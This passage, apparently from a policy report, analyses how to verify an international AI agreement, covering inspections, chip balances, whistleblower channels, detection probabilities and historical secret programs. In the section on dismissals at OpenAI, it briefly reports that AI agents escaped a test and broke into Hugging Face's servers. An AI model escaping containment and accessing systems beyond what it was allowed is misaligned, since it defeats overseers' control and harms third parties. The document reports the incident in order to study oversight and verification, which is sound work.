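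The challenge inspection is the strongest right on paper, but no state has used it. A state that demands one publicly accuses another, may reveal what its spies know, invites a demand in return, and looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. The IAEA can ask for access under the Additional Protocol without accusing anyone, which probably explains why it does so regularly. But most of these visits are to places the state has itself reported. Elsewhere the agency may ask to take environmental samples, and a state that cannot admit the inspectors need only make every reasonable effort to satisfy them in some other way. Samples would be useless for AI, so the equivalent clause in an AI agreement would have to give inspectors a right to look inside.

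An AI agreement could avoid the stigma by giving each side a fixed number of visits a year that require no stated reason. The speed of access would also matter. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host can wait up to four and a half days after inspectors reach the country before letting them inside the site's perimeter. A host could remove a few racks in that time, but at eight chips to a server, the hidden program would have to move 2,500 servers, and satellites might well see the trucks.

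### How inspectors checked South Africa's past

South Africa provides the best evidence that inspectors can judge a declaration complete. It had secretly built six nuclear weapons and taken them apart before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. It then declared its nuclear material to the IAEA without mentioning the bombs.

The IAEA's board asked inspectors to check that South Africa's declared nuclear inventory was complete. They mainly needed to establish how much highly enriched uranium a pilot plant had produced over more than a decade. They used the plant's operating records to estimate what it could have made, then compared the result with the declared stock. In September 1992 they reported no evidence that the inventory was incomplete. The following March, President F. W. de Klerk revealed the nuclear weapons program, and the government opened its former weapons sites and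 records to the inspectors. IAEA safeguards staff then audited the disarmament as well, which they have done in no other completeness check.

Inspectors in South Africa reconstructed years of secret production that they had never watched. Inspectors could try something similar with AI chips, comparing a host's purchase ledgers, electricity bills and maintenance records with what its suppliers had shipped. But South Africa had already given up its weapons and wanted the world to believe it. A host with a hidden program would want the investigation to fail, and might stop cooperating when the questions became difficult, as North Korea did.

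In South Africa, inspectors found no gap in the uranium inventory, then learned six months later that some of the uranium had been in bombs. Similarly, inspectors might account for every chip in a host state and still not know what the chips had been used for before the agreement began.

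## Whistleblower channels and staff interviews

Removing chips from a building removes almost all the evidence of what they were used for, but the people who installed, ran and paid for them remember. Someone on the hidden program's staff could tell the observing state where the 20,000 chips are, what they are being used to train and who gave the order. It is difficult to get such a person to talk, and to get the message past a government that wants to stop it.

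### Who would know

Baker and colleagues list the employees who would have information about each kind of violation.

| Violation | Employees who would know something |
|---|---|
| A false or prohibited entry in a declaration | Researchers and engineers on the project; managers and officials who ordered or coordinated the violation; specialists who deceive the monitoring devices, if there are any |
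| Undeclared use of a declared cluster | Researchers, officials and specialists as above; staff who manage or oversee the cluster |
| A hidden cluster | Researchers, officials and specialists as above; people who design, build, maintain and guard the site; suppliers of chips, energy and other equipment; finance, procurement and legal staff |

The list of people involved is longest for a hidden cluster, which is also the violation that observers in a declared laboratory are least likely to notice. A team can mislabel a training run from its existing offices, but a hidden site needs electricians to connect 20 megawatts, drivers to deliver 2,500 servers, and an accountant to pay for hardware that no declared site received.

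Evading other checks tends to create more witnesses. A host could hide a data center from satellites by putting it underwater, but few companies know how to build one there, and their employees would learn of the project. Tampering with monitoring devices would probably require hardware security researchers. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has perhaps 100 to 200 of them, few enough for a verifier to offer most a private meeting.

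Many witnesses would not realize they had seen a violation. The electrician might believe the building was a lawful military data center, and the accountant might assume somebody else had declared the servers. Their knowledge becomes evidence only when they can compare it with the host's declaration and see that the building or the servers are missing from it. Whistleblowing therefore depends on declarations almost as much as chip accounting does.

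### How a private channel could work

Suppose an engineer at the declared laboratory wants to report that a "robustness" run was something else. Encryption would protect her report on its way to the verifier, but not from a camera behind her chair or a computer that her government had tampered with. Baker and colleagues propose that she report in person, in a building that the verifier physically secures near her workplace.

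The host would have to send all relevant employees there at regular intervals, so that a visit would not mark anyone as an informer. Every visit would last the same amount of time, whether or not the employee had anything to report.

Inside, the engineer would read the declarations about her work, such as the training code and how computing power was divided among projects, on a computer loaded by the host. A representative of each side would supervise, but neither could see her screen. The verifier would take a cryptographic hash of the files, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters them. The verifier could then compare it with the hash of the official declaration to confirm that she had read the same version.

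She would then say whether the declaration matched what she knew. If the run had used mostly programming tasks, she could say so and explain where to look for proof, but she could not hand over the model, the data or the code. The two sides would agree in advance on what the verifier may ask. If an interviewer tried to learn trade secrets, employees could tell the host.

The verifier would next look for independent confirmation, perhaps in the job logs or by visiting a building. It would pay a reward only after finding it, because paying for unconfirmed reports would encourage people to invent them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, runs a program of this kind. It awarded about $600 million to whistleblowers in 2023, and each reward is 10 to 30 percent of the fines the tip helped collect. An AI agreement might produce no fines to share, so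 its members would have to fund the rewards themselves. A reward large enough to persuade an electrician might not tempt an engineer who earns $3 million a year.

Baker and colleagues also suggest offering whistleblowers asylum or refugee status. Someone who exposed a government's most important secret could hardly go on living under that government, and the offer would have to include the person's family. Asylum would also be hard to provide, because the verifier's building would be on the host's territory and the whistleblower would still have to cross a border.

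The larger weakness is that the list of visitors would not include the staff of a separate hidden program. Baker and colleagues note that if the host sends impostors or leaves some people out, those who do come can reveal the deception. But the laboratory's staff might never have heard of the people working on the hidden program.

The observing state could reduce this problem by drawing up its own list. The invented host state has about 10,000 people with the skills to contribute to restricted research, and the observing state could identify many of them from publications and old staff records. If each came for a half-hour interview once a year, the interviews would take 5,000 hours, about a year's work for three interviewers. The hidden program's engineers would then have to come too, or the host would have to explain why they hadn't.

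There are too many builders and suppliers for this. The chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000 employees. Baker and colleagues think anonymous internet tools may be good enough for people the state doesn't watch closely, a group that probably includes most electricians.

A channel open to so many people would also produce some mistaken reports. If one visitor in 2,000 made a false report, the verifier would receive five a year from the 10,000 visitors. With seven visits a year to suspect buildings, it could check every one that gave an address.

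### Interviews with staff who don't want to talk

Unlike whistleblower channels, staff interviews can uncover a violation that no one meant to reveal. Interviewers can question people who are loyal to the host, or who have never thought of themselves as witnesses. They might ask four engineers separately what a certain cluster was used for in March and look for inconsistencies in their answers.

Better lie detectors would help against people who have agreed on a story, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more optimistic about people as sources, expecting both interviews and whistleblower programs to be effective and noting that both have strong precedents. How well either works probably depends on how afraid the staff are, which no agreement can fully control.

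Few inspectors have had stronger legal rights to interview people than those in Iraq. In November 2002, UN Security Council Resolution 1441 let them interview Iraqis without any official present, and take them and their families abroad to do it. Yet when the inspectors asked for private interviews that winter, many scientists refused to talk without a witness or a tape recorder. Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles to hide, although the refusals had looked like signs of a cover-up. Some of the scientists had evidently feared what the government would suspect them of saying.

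Interviewers also need to know whom to ask. They won't invite an engineer in a hidden program who isn't on any list, and one they do invite can describe a job the host invented for her.

### The chance that somebody talks

Let *N* be the number of insiders and *p* the chance that any one of them reports the program within a year. If they decide independently, the chance *P* that at least one reports follows the same formula as the chance of finding misuse in a sample of jobs:

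P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If *p* is 0.3 percent, the observing state would have about a 59 percent chance each year of receiving a report from the 300 people in the hypothetical hidden program. If AI agents let the program run with 30 people, the chance would fall to about 9 percent.

The result depends at least as much on *p*, which nobody knows. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes tried to estimate it from three American secrets that insiders helped expose: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program, the Tuskegee study (in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated), and the FBI's use of unsound forensic evidence. For each secret, Grimes took the number of people who might have known and the number of years it lasted, and assumed that it had a 50% chance of being exposed within that time.

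Grimes counted 30,000 people and six years for PRISM, which gives each person about a 0.0004 percent chance per year of leaking the secret. Tuskegee gives almost the same figure. The FBI case, with 500 people over six years, gives about 0.025 percent. Grimes used the lowest rate to argue that a faked moon landing, which would have involved some 411,000 people, would have been exposed within four years.

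Critics have objected that all three secrets came out, so the sample omits secrets that never did and the estimated leak rates may be too high. Others have pointed out that Grimes counted entire workforces. Most of the 30,000 people at the National Security Agency probably didn't know about PRISM, and if only 1,000 did, the leak rate per person who knew was thirty times higher. The two errors work in opposite directions, and nobody can say which is larger.

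| Yearly chance that an insider reports (p) | Chance of a report from 300 insiders | Chance from 30 insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0004% (Grimes's lowest rate) | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.025% (Grimes's highest rate) | 7% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 3% |
| 0.3% (assumed here) | 59% | 9% |
| 1% | 95% | 26% |

The assumed 0.3 percent is about twelve times Grimes's highest rate, so the 59 percent is an optimistic figure. A good channel might justify some of that optimism, because the people who exposed Grimes's three secrets had no secure room to visit and no promise of asylum, and most expected to suffer for it. But a cheating government would choose its staff for loyalty and watch them more closely than the US Public Health Service watched its doctors.

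Insiders don't decide independently either, because they work under the same guards, hear the same warnings and see what happens to the first person who complains. Suppose there is an even chance that the host's security is so good that nobody ever reports, and that otherwise each insider has a 0.6 percent chance of reporting in a year. The average is still 0.3 percent, but the chance of a report from 300 insiders falls from 59 to 42 percent. Under this assumption, it can't exceed 50 percent, however many people the program employs or however long it runs.

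Employees can also encourage each other to come forward. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, note that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a joint letter in 2024, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." A group of witnesses is more credible than one, but because witnesses tend to come forward together, their number is weak evidence of how often anyone comes forward.

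### Vanunu, Kamel and secrets that held

Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear center near Dimona, is the closest example of the kind of insider an observing state would hope for. American scientists visited the center several times in the 1960s and found no sign of weapons work, but they did not see the underground plant that separated plutonium. Vanunu worked in that plant, smuggled in a camera, and in 1986 gave his photographs and an account of the work to the Sunday Times of London. Experts who examined his evidence concluded that Israel could have made 100 to 200 nuclear weapons, far more than most people had assumed.

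One technician had thus revealed what repeated visits to the same site had missed. But the plant had by then been running for about twenty years. The Sunday Times reported that about 150 employees had access to it, so there was one disclosure in roughly 3,000 person-years, or 0.03 percent per person per year. That is close to Grimes's highest estimate and a tenth of the rate assumed above. Vanunu had also left his job before he talked. Israeli agents lured him to Rome, abducted him before the article appeared, and took him to Israel, where he spent 18 years in prison.

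The second case involved resident observers. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programs, fled to Jordan. UN inspectors had been working in Iraq for four years and had kept a permanent monitoring center in Baghdad since the previous year. Within weeks of the defection, Iraq admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, and that in 1990 it had begun a crash program to build a nuclear weapon from reactor fuel under IAEA safeguards. Iraqi officials led the inspectors to boxes of documents at Kamel's chicken farm and blamed him for hiding them.

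The inspectors had already forced Iraq to admit in July that it had produced biological agents, by tracing its imports of growth medium for bacteria. But Iraq still denied having put the agents into weapons until it feared what Kamel would say. Much of the new information came from the Iraqi government rather than from him. A defector may therefore help the observing state even before he speaks, if the host rushes to confess first.

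Kamel was an unusual insider because he belonged to the ruling family, had quarreled with it, and could drive across the border. No observer in Baghdad had won his trust. His evidence was also used selectively. American officials later cited his defection as proof of what inspectors miss, but they seldom mentioned that he had told the UN he ordered the destruction of Iraq's prohibited weapons. In February 1996 he returned to Iraq on a promise of pardon, and the regime had him killed within days.

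Other secrets lasted much longer. Around 9,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking center, at its wartime peak, and the public learned almost nothing of its success until the 1970s. However, a Soviet spy on the staff had passed some of the decoded messages to Moscow. An observing state could likewise learn of a hidden AI program from a leak that never became public.

The Soviet biological weapons program is a more discouraging precedent, because it was a large treaty violation by a state that controlled its people's movements. From the early 1970s, Biopreparat developed weapons behind a front of civilian pharmaceutical research. It employed some 30,000 people at its peak. The first senior insider to defect, the institute director Vladimir Pasechnik, reached Britain in 1989, about fifteen years after the program began. One such defection in roughly 450,000 person-years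 is a rate of 0.0002 percent a year. At that rate, 300 insiders would have less than one chance in a thousand of producing a report in a given year. Most of the 30,000 probably knew only the cover story, so the rate among those who understood the program was higher, but perhaps not by enough to be reassuring.

### What the law protects in 2026

National laws mostly protect people who report a company to their own government. Under an AI agreement, the government might be the one cheating, and the person would then have to report it to foreigners.

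The European Union has the broadest protection. Its 2019 whistleblower directive protects workers, including contractors, from retaliation if they report breaches of EU law in certain fields. From August 2026, the AI Act extends this protection to workers who report breaches of the Act itself. But the Act does not apply to AI systems made exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, and a host state would probably describe a hidden program that way.

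The United States has no single federal whistleblower law. Sayidali and colleagues explain that one statute protects federal employees who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, while private-sector workers are protected only for reporting particular kinds of wrongdoing. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would apply the same standard to AI company staff, protecting those who report a dangerous system even if it broke no law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Their version would also cover contractors, including many of the builders and suppliers on Baker and colleagues' list. The amendment was still a proposal when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August.

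California's SB 53 is already in force. According to Sayidali and colleagues, it protects staff who report a danger only if the danger could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. The law also covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks, so it would not protect an accountant who reported an unexplained order for chips.

China has no equivalent law for AI company staff. Its rules on generative AI let people complain to the authorities about a service, and its market regulators have paid rewards since 2021 for reports of serious violations, with larger rewards for insiders. Reporting to a foreign inspector is riskier, because Chinese criminal law punishes giving state secrets to foreign organizations with long prison terms and, in the worst cases, death. American law also makes it a crime to pass classified defense information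 to a foreign government.

An AI agreement would therefore have to change the law in each member state to make it legal to tell the verifier about violations, even classified ones. Scher and colleagues' agreement would need this change because it relies on whistleblowers both to enforce its limits on research and to help locate chips. Staff would also have to believe that the new law would protect them, and a host willing to hide 20,000 chips might be willing to break that law too.

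### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute in October 2026 shows how unclear the rules can be even when a company invites outsiders in. In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It asked METR to investigate, and the safety researcher Tomek Korbak became METR's technical contact. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September Sam Altman matched Anthropic's commitment to give outside evaluators embedded access. About three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

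OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company did not publish the details. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

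Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Korbak, Wang and Balesni say in their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that policies for the investigation were still being written while Korbak worked on it, and that he tried to follow them as they stood.

Of the other two, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning readable to human monitors. The letter says that board members and senior executives knew of this work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She also says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported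 it within minutes. All three deny leaking a story about OpenAI's models to the press.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it could not publish, and a company can punish a real breach of confidentiality without wanting to silence anyone. But staff will decide whether to talk to an evaluator based on what they believe happened. Korbak and others say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and Wang warned those who remain that they "could be next, without being told why". If such fear halved *p* in the hidden program from 0.3 to 0.15 percent, the chance that at least one of 300 insiders would report it would fall from 59 to 36 percent.

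The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, and they urged it to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators. Their most useful request for the purposes of a treaty was that OpenAI state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. Observers in a laboratory would need a similar statement in writing before their first conversation with staff, because an engineer who has to guess what is allowed will probably say nothing.

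### Someone to approach

An observer who has worked in the laboratory for a year is easier to approach than a stranger in a secured building. Staff will have seen whether the observer keeps confidences and understands the work. Without deciding to become a whistleblower, an engineer could mention over lunch that a colleague's job title makes no sense. The observer could then explain how the private channel works and what the law protects. Colleagues and cameras can see who talks to whom in the laboratory, so the observer could suggest that the engineer save the rest for her next visit to the verifier's building.

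This should raise *p* for on-site misuse. It might also help expose a hidden program that borrows the laboratory's staff or makes them cover for missing chips, since people who had seen only a small part of it would have someone to ask.

The hidden program's own staff have no such person. They work in another building, perhaps another city, and may never meet a foreign observer. If the program recruited its 300 people without regard to where they worked, about 15 would come from the declared laboratory. If knowing an observer doubled the chance that each of those 15 would report, from 0.3 to 0.6 percent a year, the program's overall chance of exposure would rise from 59 to 61 percent. A careful host would recruit nobody who had worked with the observers, and the chance would stay at 59 percent.

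## How much assurance the measures give together

An observing state can ask for all of observers, chip accounting, searches and whistleblower channels, in the hope that one will detect what another misses. How likely that is depends on which violations each measure can reveal and whether the measures tend to fail together.

### Where each measure can find a violation

The table rates, as a matter of judgment, each measure against the four subgoals that Baker and colleagues set out. "Strong" means the measure could by itself find most of the serious violations that the subgoal covers. "Partial" means it would find some of them, and "none" means it would find one only by luck.

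| Measure | 1.A: declared uses are accurate | 1.B: declared uses are allowed | 2.A: no undeclared uses of declared clusters | 2.B: no undeclared clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint staffing in declared laboratories | Strong | Strong | Partial | None |
| Chip balance | None | None | None | Partial |
| Chip-hour balance, with reruns of some jobs | Partial | None | Partial | None |
| Satellites, purchase records and visits to suspect buildings | None | None | None | Partial |
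| Whistleblower channels and staff interviews | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| National intelligence | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

The two strong ratings assume that observers can read code and job logs and are good at recognizing disguised work.

Joint staffing does not cover hidden programs, the last column of the table. Four other measures partly cover them, and none requires anyone to work inside a safety laboratory. If an observing state traded those four measures for better observer access, it would learn most about the violations that a careful cheater would avoid.

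Koopmanschap and Barten found that published proposals also put more effort into preventing cheating at monitored sites than into finding hidden ones. Two of the eight proposals they compared include no measure for detecting hidden facilities.

### The chance that every measure misses the program

In the invented host state, the observers have a 5 percent chance of noticing the hidden program within a year. The chip balance has a 38 percent chance of revealing it, and at least one of the program's 300 insiders has a 59 percent chance of reporting it. We assume that searches, including leads from intelligence agencies, have a 30 percent chance of finding it. This is between the 49 percent estimated for seven well-chosen visits and the 17 percent estimated when the host conceals the site carefully.

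If the measures fail independently, the chance that all four miss the program is the product of their separate chances of missing it. With slightly less rounded figures for the chip balance and the insiders, that is

0.95 × 0.622 × 0.406 × 0.70 = 0.168

The observing state therefore has about an 83 percent chance of finding the program. If the year passes and nothing turns up, its suspicion falls from 20 percent to about 4.0 percent. (This treats the chip balance as if it never raised a false alarm. Allowing for its 5 percent false-alarm rate would add about 0.2 percentage points.)

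Leaving out one measure at a time shows how much each contributes.

| Measure left out | Suspicion that remains if the others find nothing |
|---|---|
| Observers | 4.2% |
| Searches | 5.7% |
| Chip balance | 6.3% |
| Insiders | 9.4% |

Removing the observers would raise the remaining suspicion by only 0.2 percentage points, but removing the insiders would more than double it. This is a concern because the insiders' figure, 59 percent, is the least certain of the four.

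The chance that someone reports a hidden program may also be the first to fall. If AI agents let the program run with 30 people instead of 300, that chance drops to about 9 percent, and a year without findings leaves the suspicion near 8.6 percent. The chip balance then matters most, and without it the suspicion would stay at about 13 percent.

The measures could perform even worse in the first year of a real agreement. The balance might have a standard error of 100,000 chips, which is plausible given how little anyone knows about smuggling, and insiders might report at the lowest rate in Grimes's study of exposed secrets. The four measures together would then have only about a 38 percent chance of finding a hidden program, and if they found nothing, the estimated probability that one exists would fall from 20 percent to 13 percent.

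### Observers who count chips

So far we have counted only what the observers might notice in one laboratory. They could contribute much more by improving the chip balance, if the agreement let them read the serial number of every chip at every large declared site and the purchase and disposal records kept there.

This would mainly help analysts estimate how many chips the host ought to have, which is the main source of error. Serial numbers would show which of the declared chips had come through smugglers or second-hand dealers. Purchase records might name the dealers, and analysts could then trace what else those dealers had sold. For chips made in the host state, serial numbers could help analysts estimate total production, as Allied statisticians did with the numbers on captured German tanks. Observers could also watch workers destroy old chips instead of trusting a report.

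Suppose this work cut the standard error for imports from 12,000 chips to 8,500, for domestic production from 8,000 to 5,000, and for retired chips from 4,000 to 1,600. The combined error would fall from about 15,000 chips to about 10,000, and the chance that the balance would reveal the 20,000 hidden chips would rise from 38 percent to 64 percent. If all four measures still found nothing, the suspicion would fall to about 2.4 percent.

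The observers would thus reduce the suspicion by 0.2 percentage points through what they noticed in the laboratory and by another 1.6 points through counting. A host state could resist by giving its chips random serial numbers or keeping poor records of its purchases, so the agreement would have to set rules for both.

An inspector with a barcode scanner could do the counting without understanding AI research, so the objection that this isn't really joint staffing is largely right. An observing state that cares mostly about hidden programs should therefore bargain for access to data centers before desks in the laboratory. But one useful check requires observers who know the research. They can read the job logs to see how efficiently the laboratory uses its chips, which inspectors would otherwise have to assume when calculating the chip-hour balance. This helps detect undeclared uses of declared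 clusters, but it doesn't help locate an undeclared cluster.

### Why the measures may fail together

All of these results are too favorable, because a single decision by the host state could defeat several measures at once. It might run the program as a classified military project. Guards would then have a legal excuse to turn inspectors away, staff who talked would risk prosecution for revealing state secrets, and the army could buy chips through channels that no civilian auditor sees. Or the host might build the site well before it signed the agreement. The chips would be missing from the first declaration, the builders would have left, and satellite images would show no new construction.

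Suppose that, if the host has a hidden program, there is a one-in-five chance that it is hidden so well that no measure can find it. Suppose also that each measure works somewhat better than before in the other cases, so that its average chance of detection stays the same. A year without findings then leaves the suspicion at 6.2 percent instead of 4.0. Better chip counts would lower it only to 5.3 percent instead of 2.4. Even if the measures were certain to find every program that was not perfectly hidden, finding nothing could not lower the suspicion below 4.8 percent.

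The measures also depend on one another when the results of some decide whether others are used. If inspectors visit suspect buildings only when the chip balance raises an alarm or an insider sends a tip, they will make few visits in a year with few alarms or tips. Finding nothing in those visits is then weak evidence against a hidden program. Inspectors could avoid this problem by making some visits every year regardless of what the other measures find.

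Baker and colleagues are more hopeful. They describe six "largely independent" layers of verification, and evading one can create witnesses for another. For instance, someone with experience in hardware manufacturing told them that many people at a chipmaker would normally learn of a change to an existing chip's design, so a host would struggle to sabotage its chips that way in secret.

This is an advantage when the host needs outside specialists. It is weaker when one loyal team can do everything, and it doesn't help against a host that avoids the monitored chips altogether. The layers may use independent methods, but the same adversary can plan against all of them at once.

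### Can tracking chips expose a large program?

An AI Frontiers article argues that undeclared computing power can be detected. Its plan is to require the leading chip producers to hand over their production and sales records, compare these with the computing power that visible projects declare, and use satellite images and electricity data as an extra precaution. According to the article, the United States and China should be able to "confidently measure the number of chips that exist".

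These measures cover undeclared clusters only partially, and their usefulness depends on how large the program is relative to the error in the records. With a standard error of 15,000 chips, the balance would detect 50,000 hidden chips 95 percent of the time, but with an error of 100,000 it would detect them only 13 percent of the time. The observing state also needs to know how many chips are in one country, and producers' records would give a less accurate count of those than of chips worldwide.

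Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that searches can rule out hidden facilities, but they concede that one equivalent to 100,000 H100s would be difficult to conceal. They also say that intelligence agencies may have abilities that public research does not reflect, and that their own estimates for deliberate concealment are very uncertain. Their disagreement with AI Frontiers about very large programs is therefore smaller than it first appears. They disagree most about programs the size of the invented one, which is big enough to matter but small enough to fall within the error.

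Their paper also gives a reason to expect searches to become harder. As algorithms improve, a dangerous program needs less power, so searchers have to examine smaller data centers, which are far more numerous. They cite an estimate that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

In an online discussion of the AI Frontiers proposal, a reader objected that inspectors would not have access to a classified site. A defender replied that uranium enrichment plants are also very hard to hide, and that other states can punish a country for refusing inspectors without knowing what happens inside the site. The comparison with enrichment is weaker than it sounds, because inspectors visited Iraq's enrichment plant at Tarmiya without recognizing it. The argument about refusal is better, but it applies only to a site that someone has already found.

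### Would a program that escaped detection matter?

The MIRI staff who drafted the model treaty expect some chips and some research to escape its controls. They think this would be too little to support a serious attempt at superintelligence, partly because hidden chips wear out and partly because a hidden team could not test its methods on the large monitored clusters without exposing them. But one team member's guess of the number of unmonitored H100-equivalents ranges from 10,000 to 500,000. A state that gathered every untracked chip would therefore have between half and twenty-five times the computing power of the invented program.

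Scher, who is also at MIRI, gives an informal estimate, which he calls speculative, that a ban would cut total effort on the most advanced AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, because most people and companies obey the law and investors would leave. The estimate applies better to companies and independent researchers than to a government program, whose staff would have official orders and no reason to fear their own police.

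MIRI's drafters therefore also rely on deterrence, with penalties that could extend to destroying a cheater's AI infrastructure. The penalty needed depends heavily on the chance of detection. Suppose a host that is caught gains nothing and suffers a penalty. With an 83 percent chance of getting caught, a penalty worth about a fifth of the expected gain would make cheating unprofitable on average. With observers alone, and a 5 percent chance, the penalty would have to be worth nineteen times the gain.

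This supports MIRI's view that an agreement can work even if some cheating would succeed. But a severe penalty also requires strong evidence. An alarm from the chip balance raises the suspicion of cheating only to 65 percent, and few governments would attack another country's data centers on that basis. A witness's photographs or a visit to the building would be far more persuasive.

*Introducing Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, proposes a different way to make hidden programs less dangerous. The two countries would move nearly all their chips into licensed data centers that the other side's auditors could inspect. They would then let the declared stock of chips grow while strictly limiting new algorithms. A reply in the comments on *additional research for plan a* gives the reason: "Algorithms diffuse to covert projects, but compute doesn't". A hidden program that copied a leaked method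 would still lack the chips to match the declared data centers, and it would fall further behind as the declared stock grew.

The same post reports an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson, who calls the growing stock of chips "dry tinder". If the agreement collapsed, its members could quickly use all those chips for the research it had prohibited. The gap in joint staffing matters more under a halt like MIRI's, where 20,000 hidden chips might eventually take the lead because everyone else has stopped. Under Plan A they would compete with a much larger declared effort, so missing them would do less harm.

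### What is ready to use

Baker and colleagues judge that whistleblower programs and interviews could start soon, since both have precedents and need no new technology. They say it is unclear how effective either would be. This fits the "partial" ratings in the table and the calculation, in which insiders contribute the most and their figure is the least certain.

The three technical layers could get better ratings, but they are unfinished. Security features built into the chips could record what the chips do, but current versions can probably be hacked, and chips without secure versions might need to be replaced. Engineers would have to redesign some of the most advanced hardware in the data center to fit devices that intercept data passing between chips. Power sensors would be simpler, but keeping the error small might require one for every chip, or 960,000 in the invented host state. Even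 perfect devices would monitor only the chips that had them, so finding older hidden chips would still depend on searches and informants.

Other work from 2026 is similarly cautious. Shih and colleagues divide verification into approaches based on oversight, proof or infrastructure, and treat them as complementary. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem and expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best way to find covert projects. He is also unsure how easily countries could verify limits on research.

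Support for embedded outsiders has grown anyway. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) discuss a call by the leaders of several AI companies for slower development. Leicht says embedded evaluators seem to be the "most obvious mechanism" for checking that companies comply, while Singer calls the science of verification "nascent".

The table supports Leicht's judgment well for promises made by companies. Most of the likely violations would take place in declared laboratories, and a company would struggle to hide a large data center from its own government. The judgment does not apply to a rival state's promise, because the state could help to hide the site. China's foreign ministry rejected the companies' call in September as fearmongering, though Singer thinks its position may change if Chinese companies see serious risks in their own models.

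### What an inspectorate could truthfully report

The IAEA issues separate findings on declared material and on all material, and an AI inspectorate could follow its example. The findings below are worded for the invented host state and assume that the observers' counts have reduced the error in the chip balance to 10,000. Each row adds to the measures in the row above.

| Measures in place | Wording the inspectorate could defend if it found nothing |
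|---|---|
| Observers in one declared laboratory | We found no indication of prohibited work in this laboratory during the year. We draw no conclusion about any other place. |
| Chip counts and chip-hour balances at all large declared sites | The declared chips are where the host state reported them, and we found no indication of large undeclared uses. We draw no conclusion about chips that the host state may not have declared. |
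| A chip balance for the whole country | The records show no shortage large enough to raise our alarm. We had a 95 percent chance of noticing a shortage of 33,000 chips, and could easily have missed one of 10,000. |
| Searches, visits to suspect buildings, whistleblower channels and interviews | We found no indication of a hidden program. We would probably have found one of 20,000 chips, if our assumptions about insiders and concealment are right. |

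The statement about the chip balance names a size because readers could take "no significant shortage" to mean that nothing serious was missing. At this level of error, the balance would fail to detect 10,000 hidden chips about three times in four. The inspectorate should also publish the shortage it measured, even when it is too small to trigger an alarm, because the observing state may want to judge for itself whether 15,000 missing chips are a bookkeeping error.

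The word "probably" in the last row is justified only under fairly good conditions. With the improved balance, the four measures would have a 90 percent chance of finding the program if they failed independently, and about a 72 percent chance if the program had only 30 insiders and a one-in-five chance of perfect concealment. In the pessimistic first year described earlier, the chance was about 38 percent, so the inspectorate would have to write that it would probably have missed the program.

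None of these packages would justify saying that the host state has no hidden program. If the inspectorate loses the access that a finding relied on, it should withdraw the finding and say why. This would apply if the host closed a large data center to the people counting chips, or stopped some employees from visiting the whistleblower channel. The IAEA similarly withheld its conclusion about some of Iran's nuclear material for 2025.
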